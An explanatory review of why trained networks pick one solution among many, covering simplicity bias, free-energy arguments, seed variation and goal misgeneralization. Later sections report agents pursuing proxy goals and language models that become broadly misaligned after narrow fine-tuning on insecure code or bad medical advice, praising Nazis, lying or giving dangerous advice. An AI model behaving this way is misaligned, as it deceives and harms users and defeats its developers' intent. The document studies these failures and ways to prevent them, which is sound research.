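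In their other experiments, Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the categories using that feature alone. Networks relied entirely on a feature that needed one piece, even when 249 features that needed several pieces predicted the category equally well.

The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less predictive. In one test, it could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks ignored the complex features and scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data but only about 95% on new data. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and got every new example right.

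Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a "feature", so researchers build artificial datasets like these, in which the features are obvious. In real data, a feature rarely predicts every label on its own. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) describes experiments in which simple features predicted the labels only for some subgroups of the data, and the networks continued to use complex features as well.

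Networks can also ignore the simpler feature. Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, added an extra channel to CIFAR-10 photographs, containing a pattern that let a single straight boundary separate the classes. A plain, fully connected network always used the pattern. Two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, used it only when it lay in a direction to which their output was already sensitive before training. Otherwise they learned to classify the photographs instead, a much more complicated solution with worse test accuracy.

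So the number of straight pieces doesn't guide these networks. The architecture works like one of Goodman's languages, in which some patterns are easy to express and others are hard, and the easy ones may not be those a person would call simple.

### How much data a complex solution needs

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) try to predict which feature a network will use by treating learning as compression. Their theory is that a network learns the solution that needs the fewest bits in total. This total is the number of bits it takes to describe the solution, which is fixed, plus the number it takes to correct the solution's predictions, which is added up over the training examples.

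Their task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is above or below 5. The digit's colour is a simple shortcut. The pictures can also carry one of many random watermarks, which reveal the source of the picture and so help to predict its label. Some made-up costs show how the theory works:

| Feature used | Fixed cost (bits) | Extra cost per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 200 | 0.12 |
| Shape of the digit | 1,200 | 0.02 |
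| Watermarks | 5,200 | 0 |

With these numbers, colour is favoured up to 10,000 examples, the digit's shape (the intended feature) from there to 200,000, and the watermarks after that. So simplicity bias first works against the intended feature, then favours it over a more complex proxy. Collecting more data from the same sources can make a model less reliable on data from elsewhere if it takes the total past 200,000.

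Marty and colleagues varied how predictive and how complex the features were and recorded when trained networks switched from one feature to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the real networks switched gradually. The predictions may work so well partly because Marty and colleagues estimate a feature's complexity from how much data a network needs to learn it, so the measure already reflects how easily networks learn that feature.

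More data only helps when one solution predicts the training distribution better than the other. If a proxy and the intended solution predict it equally well, the simpler one is still preferred however much data there is.

### The free-energy formula

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, leads to a similar trade-off. It describes Bayesian learning, which starts with a probability for every setting of the parameters and updates these probabilities as data come in. The updated probabilities are the posterior. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the theory to explain how training could end at an unintended solution. After n examples, the region around a solution has a posterior probability roughly proportional to e^(−F), where

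F = n × loss + λ × ln n.

F is the free energy, so the solution with lower F is more probable. The loss is the average negative log of the probability the model gives to the right answer, and λ is the local learning coefficient.

The coefficient λ measures how complex a solution is by how quickly the loss rises around it. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) defines λ using the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within a small tolerance of the solution's own loss. When the tolerance is halved, this volume shrinks by a factor that approaches 2^λ as the tolerance goes to zero.

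If the loss rises with the square of the distance in some direction, halving the tolerance shrinks the width in that direction by a factor of √2, which adds 1/2 to λ. A direction in which the loss doesn't change adds nothing. The podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (AXRP) gives the example of a model with ten parameters, where λ is 5 at a solution where the loss rises like a sum of ten squares and 4 at one where it rises like a sum of eight.

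Suppose these two solutions have equal loss. After 1,000 examples, the posterior is concentrated where the total loss over the examples is within about 1 of its minimum. This limits each of the squared directions to a width of roughly 1/√1,000, or 1/32. The simpler solution has two fewer directions with this limit, so it keeps about 32 × 32, or 1,000, times as much probability. The formula gives the same ratio, because a gap of 1 in λ changes F by ln 1,000. After a million examples, the ratio is about a million. More data from the same distribution therefore strengthens the preference for the simpler solution, whether or not it is the intended one.

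Now suppose the simpler solution is slightly worse, with a loss 0.001 higher and a λ lower by 10. It still has the lower free energy as long as

0.001 × n < 10 × ln n,

which holds up to about 117,000 examples. The change is abrupt. At 110,000 examples, the simpler solution is still about 440 times as probable as the accurate one, and at 130,000 the accurate one is about 200,000 times as probable as the simpler one.

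A loss gap of 0.001 could mean that the two solutions agree on all but one input in 10,000, and that where they differ, the simpler one gives the right answer a probability of only about 1 in 22,000. A training set of 117,000 examples would contain about 12 of these inputs. The posterior moves to the accurate solution only after about a dozen clear counterexamples.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that training may favour a simpler solution over the intended one. For example, a model that follows a long description of human values has to handle many rare exceptions correctly, while a rule of thumb that agrees with the description on most training inputs may have a much lower λ. However, Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex solutions easier to reach, because the model has already learned much of what they require. If so, the intended objective might not be hard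 for a pretrained language model to learn. Neither group supports its argument by measuring how the two solutions compare in a real language model.

In some cases, λ doesn't favour either solution. In the linear model with two weights, the loss rises quadratically along only one direction around every perfect fit, so λ is 1/2 for the intended solution, the proxy and all the others. Which solution is favoured then depends on the probability each had before training.

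### Is this a better measure of simplicity?

The local learning coefficient, λ, answers part of the philosophers' criticism. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a theorem that, in Bayesian learning from n examples, the expected error on new data exceeds the unavoidable error by about λ/n. With λ = 5 and n = 1,000, the excess is 0.005. The theorem assumes that some setting of the parameters matches the true distribution exactly, and it covers only new data from that distribution.

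The coefficient also depends less on the choice of language than description length does. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), it stays the same under any smooth change of parameters that has a smooth inverse, such as switching from metres to feet. But it still depends on the architecture. Suppose the loss is w² around a solution at w = 0, so λ is 1/2. If the network instead uses a parameter u, with w = u³, the loss becomes u⁶ and λ drops to 1/6, although the network can compute exactly the same functions.

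### Does gradient descent follow the formula?

The formula is asymptotic (it holds as the number of examples grows without limit), and the smaller terms it leaves out could change the figures above considerably in a real network. It also describes Bayesian learning, and no theorem shows that gradient descent ends up where the posterior puts most of its probability. In the linear model, for instance, gradient descent that starts at a perfect fit stays there whatever the value of λ. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but calls its connection to ordinary training a conjecture.

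Some evidence supports the conjecture. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment with transformers that learned to do linear regression from examples in their input. During training, the networks first approached a general method with a low estimated λ, then moved to a solution with a higher λ that had memorized the training tasks. A Bayesian learner would also move from simple to complex solutions as it saw more data. In the AXRP interview, Murfet describes language models with three million parameters that developed in four or five stages, most of them hard to see in the loss curve, but says it remains unclear whether the theory's predictions matter for very large models.

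Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, proposes a mechanism by which training could favour solutions with lower λ. Take a model with two parameters, a and b, and a loss of a⁴·b². The loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the perfect fits form two crossing lines. λ is 1/2 along the line b = 0 and 1/4 along the line a = 0. If each step of gradient descent includes random noise, the noise keeps pushing a model on the line b = 0 slightly off it. The gradient then moves b back to zero, but also moves a slightly towards zero. Over many steps the model drifts to the crossing, and from then on it stays on the line with the lower λ.

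Larsson works out where such a process should end up for a broad class of loss functions, but doesn't prove that training converges there. The analysis assumes noise that is equally strong in every direction and never fades, whereas the noise from small batches disappears when a model fits every example exactly. The proof also requires a very smooth loss function, which excludes networks with ReLU activations.

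Wang and Murfet tested the idea by trying to control which solution training finds. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that two algorithms could fit perfectly. One algorithm checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other only checks that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They estimated how each training example affected each algorithm's λ, then reweighted the examples to raise the λ of the algorithm they didn't want. More of the retrained networks then learned the other algorithm, as the theory predicts. But Wang and Murfet already knew both algorithms and had networks that used each one. An engineer who wants to steer a language model away from a proxy objective would first have to identify the proxy.

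## Do models with the same score work differently inside?

Researchers can test how much the choice between solutions matters in practice by training the same model several times, changing only the random seed, and comparing the copies. Some copies with the same score behave very differently on new inputs, while others agree far more closely than expected given the huge number of possible solutions.

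### A hundred copies of BERT

The best-known experiment of this kind used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of it on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer.

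On 9,815 held-out pairs, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, which is designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. A model that uses it will answer that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Relying on the shortcut barely affected a copy's MNLI score, presumably because the shortcut gives the wrong answer on few MNLI pairs.

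D'Amour and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a general procedure. They train several models that differ only in an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, check that their held-out scores match, and then run stress tests. A stress test can compare accuracy between groups of people, use corrupted or differently collected data, or change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes as it should.

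Researchers look for differences between copies of a model that have the same score. If every copy fails equally badly, the training data may favour the wrong feature, as with the ink marks around skin lesions. If the copies fail by different amounts, the training procedure has left that behaviour to chance. They have found such differences in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

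Some differences between seeds are luck, because equally good models get slightly different scores on a finite test set, but this can't explain a range from 0% to 66.2%. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this luck from real differences between models by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of its true error was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation was real.

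### Barriers between solutions

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took pairs of McCoy and colleagues' copies, mixed their weights in varying proportions and measured the loss of each mixture on ordinary MNLI data. The loss stayed low for every mixture when both copies resisted the word-overlap shortcut, and also when both relied on it. When one copy resisted the shortcut and the other relied on it, intermediate mixtures had a higher loss than either copy.

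The copies therefore fall into two separate low-loss regions. Models in one region are sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the other treat a sentence more like an unordered set of words. The two groups of MNLI models also differed somewhat in ordinary accuracy, so the standard score gave some indication of which group a model belonged to. Juneja and colleagues found a similar split in models that detect paraphrases. Longer training moved some of these models from near the border into the better region, but models deep inside the worse region moved further into it.

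A barrier alone doesn't prove that two models behave differently. In the earlier network that outputs a·b·x, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, but their midpoint, (0, 0), always outputs zero. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that such barriers can be arbitrarily high in multi-layer regression. Models that behave differently can also have no barrier between them. In the linear model with two weights, the midpoint between the intended solution (1, 0) and the proxy (0, 0.5) is (0.5, 0.25), which also fits the training data perfectly.

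In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues conjecture that if a barrier remains between two models after allowing for symmetries, the models rely on different features of the input. The researchers added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, whose position revealed the category. Only networks trained with the box learned to rely on it. A curved path of low loss connected the two kinds of network, but no straight path did, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to match.

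They also tried to remove a network's reliance on the box by fine-tuning it on 2,500 pictures without boxes. Ordinary fine-tuning with small steps largely failed. Their own method worked much better. It rewards the network for having a barrier between its new and old weights, and for representing pictures with and without the box similarly. These are the results for networks that had first trained on data in which 80% of the pictures had a box:

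| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy without boxes | With the box in a random place | With the right box but a random picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small steps | 69.9% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
| Barrier method | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |

The two networks score almost the same on clean pictures. But when the box is present, the first network's output still depends on the box and hardly at all on the photograph, while the second network's output is unaffected by the box.

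Many barriers between separately trained networks come from symmetries. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) allowed for more kinds of symmetry than the order of neurons, and so found straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 language models, and between vision transformers. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports such paths between much larger models. The results differed between two model families, Pythia and OLMo, so they don't depend on size alone.

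### Two ways to add

Two networks can also agree on every possible input but compute their answers differently. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied does clock arithmetic by turning each number into an angle and adding the angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method Clock, and they found a second method, Pizza, in similar networks trained on addition modulo 59.

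Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 11 + 5 all come to 4, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line from the centre to 2. The network can therefore compute the sum from the line the midpoint falls on.

For inputs a and b, the two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores, where k is a whole number that sets how the numbers are spaced around the circle:

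Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The extra factor in Pizza is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If the inputs are almost opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre, so every answer scores close to zero. With k = 1 and inputs 29 apart, the factor is 0.027. A network can make up for this by using several circles with different values of k, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

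Zhong and colleagues checked this by keeping only one circle in each network. The Pizza network's accuracy dropped to 32.8%, and it failed completely for certain differences between the inputs, as the formula predicts. The Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. With all their circles, both networks were 100% accurate, so you can't tell them apart by their answers.

The architecture largely determined which algorithm a network learned. Clock has to multiply numbers, which a transformer can do with attention, the component that combines information from different positions in the input. Pizza needs only absolute values, which the other layers can compute easily. When the researchers weakened attention, networks switched from Clock to Pizza, and wider networks switched sooner. Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognizable form. Only 34% of one-layer networks and 6%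 to 12% of deeper ones passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles.

Clock and Pizza can count as different algorithms or as the same one, depending on how much detail the comparison includes. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one method related to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each group of neurons in these networks narrows down the possible answers, and only the right answer is favoured by every group. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention.

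Both descriptions can be correct. The shared one is enough to predict roughly how many circles a network will need as the modulus grows, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether it uses Clock or Pizza.

### The same picture from different parts

The two networks that draw the same skull, described earlier, differ much more than Clock and Pizza do. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same architecture but random starting weights, then trained it to copy the first one's output.

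Each network takes only a position in the picture as input, so the activity of every neuron can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some neurons correspond to the eyes or the mouth. In the trained network, the two halves become symmetric only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the whole picture.

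Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts do what one part could do, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They worry that a network organized this way will be worse at learning related things, such as a new face.

The comparison is between evolution and gradient descent, so it doesn't measure how much two ordinary training runs differ. The extension to language models is a hypothesis. One piece of evidence is that GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but always got 10 instead of 9 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Better models make fewer mistakes like this, which could mean their internal organization has improved, or only that they cover more cases.

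### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits had learned anything like Newton's law.

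Researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. Its predicted forces were poor, although a few examples should have been enough if it already used something like Newton's law. When the researchers searched for a formula that described these forces, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled the real law. In three of the five, the force didn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had been given the planets' masses and relative positions and velocities.

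This test measures what a model learns easily from a few new examples, so failing it doesn't prove that the original model contained no information about forces. But the failure is good evidence that a model can predict orbits almost perfectly without a general law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models that predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned these models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong, but frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real boards.

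In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the original model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly compute gravity.

Liu and colleagues gave transformers continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors would not build up. A model given a long stretch of the orbit then learned to fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, while one given only the last few positions learned to represent forces, as Newton did. The two methods give the same predictions for ordinary orbits, but their predictions should differ if, for example, a second star also pulled on the planet.

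### Language models that mostly agree

The experiments so far were mostly designed to find differences, and some were designed to create them. Ordinary pretraining runs can be much more consistent. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs used the same text but different starting weights and document orders.

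Accuracy on standard tests was similar across seeds at every size. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, and both had spikes in their training loss. The models also learned information about grammar and meaning at similar points in training, and ended up representing it about equally well.

The runs' individual answers agreed less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.5 by the end of training, so on questions with four options, two runs gave the same answer roughly 62% of the time. Small models have to guess on many of these questions, so some of the disagreement may come from guessing more than from different ways of solving the problem.

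*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that five training runs of each model size gave to the next word or part of a word. Early in training, the runs became very similar because they had all learned little more than how common each word is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they became less similar as they learned to use context, although every run was still getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest hardly did.

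By the end, the runs agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they differed more on rare words than they had before training. So agreement seems to grow with model size, and to be strongest where the training data provide the most evidence. Even the largest of these models is small by today's standards, so it is uncertain how far the trend continues.

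### Why networks might end up with the same representation

Some researchers expect this agreement to go much further. The Platonic representation hypothesis is that, as models and datasets grow, different models come to represent the world in the same way. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) note that the similarity observed in real models is fairly weak, but prove that it can be perfect in certain deep linear networks.

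Two layers count here as having the same representation if one can be rotated and rescaled into the other. Most solutions don't meet this condition, because one layer can distort the data in almost any way as long as the next layer undoes the distortion. The proof relies on the noise in SGD, modeled as a small added penalty on the squared size of the gradient.

In the network that outputs a·b·x, the penalty again evens out the two weights, as described earlier. With noisy labels and a·b = 1, the expected squared gradient is proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and about 100 for (10, 0.1). In wider networks, the penalty also determines how strongly each layer represents each direction in the data. Ziyin and Chuang prove that this leads to the same representation in every layer, even in networks with different depths and widths that receive differently transformed versions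 of the same data.

The theorem requires label noise that doesn't depend on the input, and it fails for general nonlinear targets. It also doesn't address underspecification, because it assumes data that determine the function completely. Every solution then gives the same outputs, and SGD only determines how the model computes them. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect agreement between an intended solution and a proxy that compute different functions.

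### When accuracy carries over

Scores on the training distribution often predict which models will work better on other data. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared many image models on familiar and shifted data. Models with higher accuracy on familiar data almost always had higher accuracy on shifted data, and a plot of the two accuracies was close to a straight line after a simple rescaling. This held for satellite pictures, new versions of standard image collections, and wildlife cameras at new locations, and across architectures and amounts of training data.

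The correlation was weaker for some artificially corrupted pictures and for tissue samples from a new hospital. It can also reverse if a shortcut such as the ink marks raises accuracy in training but is absent when the model is used. The models that rely on the shortcut most may then score best at first and worst later.

Even a strong correlation mainly helps to compare models whose scores are far apart. It can show which of two models with 70% and 90% accuracy will probably do better on new data, but it can't rank 100 copies of BERT that all scored within 1.2 points of each other, or Ginjala and colleagues' six speech-recognition models, whose scores were even closer together.

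### What a new seed changes

Changing the seed often changes where a mechanism is located without changing anything else. The attention heads in a transformer layer work in parallel and, like neurons, have no natural order. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found that the second head in layer 3 of the smallest Pythia model links an ambiguous word such as "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated". If the same computation ends up in the first head in another run, the model works just as well, but a researcher who looks only at the second head will miss it.

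Seeds seem most likely to change the mechanism when the architecture makes two methods about equally easy to learn. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, strong attention favoured Clock and weak attention favoured Pizza, so the seed mattered less at the extremes. Near the boundary, a network could learn either method, or possibly a mixture of both. Rivière and Trott found that model size also matters. When they reworded the sentences, the heads they had identified in the smallest model often failed, but several heads in the 410-million-parameter model still located the informative word.

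Copies of a model vary most in behaviour that the training data don't determine. The BERT copies gave fairly consistent results in five of the six main categories of HANS, and varied dramatically only in the one where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. If an engineer trains several copies and finds a difference like this, the data and training procedure don't determine the behaviour. If the copies agree, they may still all be wrong, and training more of them with different seeds can't reveal a proxy that the training procedure leads every copy to use. All 100 copies of BERT mislabelled the same 526 MNLI pairs, though some of those pairs probably had wrong labels. Every network that Shah and colleagues trained on digits paired with photographs relied on the digits.

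## When does training produce a proxy objective?

In a game, researchers can separate the intended objective from a proxy by moving one object and watching where the trained agent goes. Several teams have used this method to find goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills under distribution shift but uses them to pursue a proxy objective. Their experiments also show how the mix of training levels affects what an agent learns to pursue. Fine-tuning a language model on bad examples from one narrow area raises the similar question of how far the bad behaviour will spread beyond those examples.

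### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known case is CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so memorizing one route doesn't work. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still got through the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

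An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often, so the score alone can mislead. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, so the difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent might have learned a proxy other than "go right" that also fits this behaviour, such as "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. It reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time.

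The agent also has a second trained part, the critic, which estimates the reward still to come and guides the training of the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible, and in the wall test they peaked just before the agent reached the wall. So the two parts had learned different proxies from the same reward.

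In another game, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Langosco and colleagues then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. It's hard to call this a mistake, because nothing in training determined whether the colour or the shape mattered.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggests two reasons why a proxy can be easier to learn than the intended objective. The proxy may use simpler features, or it may give the agent something to aim for more often. In the game Keys and Chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up a key was almost always useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests.

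### How many distinguishing levels are enough?

In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to collect it when it was moved in testing. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere.

Preventing a proxy took more variation in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese placed somewhere in a region near one corner, and the agents used the corner as a proxy unless that region was quite large. This is probably because an agent that heads for the corner ends up close to the cheese anyway, so it loses little reward by following the proxy.

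Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose theorem about the mouse and the cheese came up earlier, measured how common distinguishing levels have to be. They built three small grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mix, needed roughly these shares before the agent learned the intended goal:

| World | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed |
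|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents did well on ordinary levels but competently pursued the proxy on levels that distinguished it from the intended goal. Much longer training helped only slightly in the one world where the researchers tried it. There is no universal threshold, since the 2% that was enough in CoinRun would have been too little in two of these worlds.

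### Training on the levels with the most regret

An engineer who knows the proxy can add more levels that expose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied minimax-regret training, which doesn't require knowing the proxy. An agent's regret on a level is the gap between the best possible average reward there and the average reward the agent gets. The aim is to train an agent to minimize its regret on the worst mix of levels an adversary could choose.

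Suppose a mouse always goes to the corner, the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of mazes, and finding it earns a reward of 1. The mouse's average regret in ordinary training is at most 0.01, so training puts little pressure on it to change. But if an adversary selects only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the regret can be close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if an agent can see the whole level and is within 0.01 of the minimax optimum, it is also within 0.01 of the best possible reward on every mix of the available levels. An agent that ignores the cheese falls short of this on mazes where the cheese isn't in the corner.

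Real training can only approximate the adversary. One method stores levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on them repeatedly. A more advanced method also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In Cheese in the Corner, when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, ordinary training produced the proxy, but all the regret-based methods produced agents that went to the cheese. The editing method worked in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000, but only when a separate program calculated the exact best score for each level.

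Without that program, the training method has to estimate the best possible score from the highest score the agent has reached on the level. In Keys and Chests, relying on this estimate made the editing method do worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels contain few chests, so the agent rarely gets a high score by luck, and the estimated regret stays low even though the true regret is high.

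When the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, the editing method prevented goal misgeneralization only if its edits could create some. So an engineer needs a simulator that can produce distinguishing levels and a reward that is correct on them, but doesn't need to know the proxy. Such a simulator and reward are much easier to provide for a maze than for a conversation.

### Fine-tuning on bad medical advice

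In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow area starts to behave badly in many others. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered this by fine-tuning models to write insecure code without warning the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

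In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why the behaviour spreads by fine-tuning a language model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. A model can fit this data with a narrow solution, giving bad advice only on medical questions, or with a broad one, giving bad answers in general. All the training questions are medical, so only questions about other subjects can distinguish the two.

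After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The researchers first tried to get the narrow solution by mixing in good advice on other subjects. When a sixth of the examples were bad, the model still became broadly misaligned. When fewer were bad, it learned neither behaviour well. Once the data was diluted enough to remove all general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

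Penalizing changes outside medicine worked. During fine-tuning, the researchers also showed the model questions from other fields and penalized it for giving different probabilities to answers than the original model did. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. The resulting model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. So a narrow solution exists and the model can represent it, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce it.

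The penalty also had to be strong enough. With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but scaling up the fine-tuned weights made the misalignment appear. These models had learned the broad solution in a suppressed form.

### Two solutions with unequal loss

Soligo and colleagues compared the broad and narrow solutions in three kinds of fine-tuning. The smallest learned a single vector to add to the model's activity in one layer, and the other two trained small sets of extra weights in that layer. The direction of the results was the same in all three.

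They first rescaled each solution to a range of sizes and measured the training loss at each. The narrow solution typically needed a larger weight norm to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the broad solution's. They then mixed random noise into the fine-tuned weights. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every noise level, so it was less stable. Finally, when they removed the penalty and continued training models that had learned the narrow solution, the models became broadly misaligned.

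The broad solution fitted the training data better than the alternative, so training could have moved the models to it just by lowering the loss, even without any preference for small or stable weights. The result therefore doesn't show a simplicity bias choosing between two equally good solutions. In the free-energy formula, a lower loss and a lower complexity would both favour the broad solution, and this experiment can't separate their effects.

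A model that is bad at everything fits medical data better than a model that is bad only at medicine. The team's tentative explanation is that the narrow model has to recognize each question as medical, and cross-entropy penalizes rare failures heavily. Suppose the broad model always gives the bad answer in the data a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of about 0.11. A narrow model might give it 0.95 on 97 questions out of 100 but only 0.01 on the three it fails to recognize. Its average loss would be about 0.19, even though it does better on nearly every question.

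Language models are very good at telling whether a question is medical, though, so it isn't obvious why this check should fail even 3% of the time. A narrow model could also avoid errors by treating doubtful cases as medical. The penalty may instead have kept the narrow model from fitting the medical data as well as it could have, but once the penalty was removed, further training led to the broad solution rather than a better narrow one.

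### The same answers in another context

Models do not always learn the broad solution, even without a penalty. In the original work on insecure code, Betley and colleagues made a second dataset with the same code, but in which the users asked for insecure code and gave an innocent reason, such as teaching a class on security. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley and colleagues hypothesised that an innocent request explains the model's behaviour without bad intentions.

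In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a technique and studied it in a harmless case. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned to do both. Then they repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When they removed the instruction and asked about other subjects, the model answered in English, though still often in capitals.

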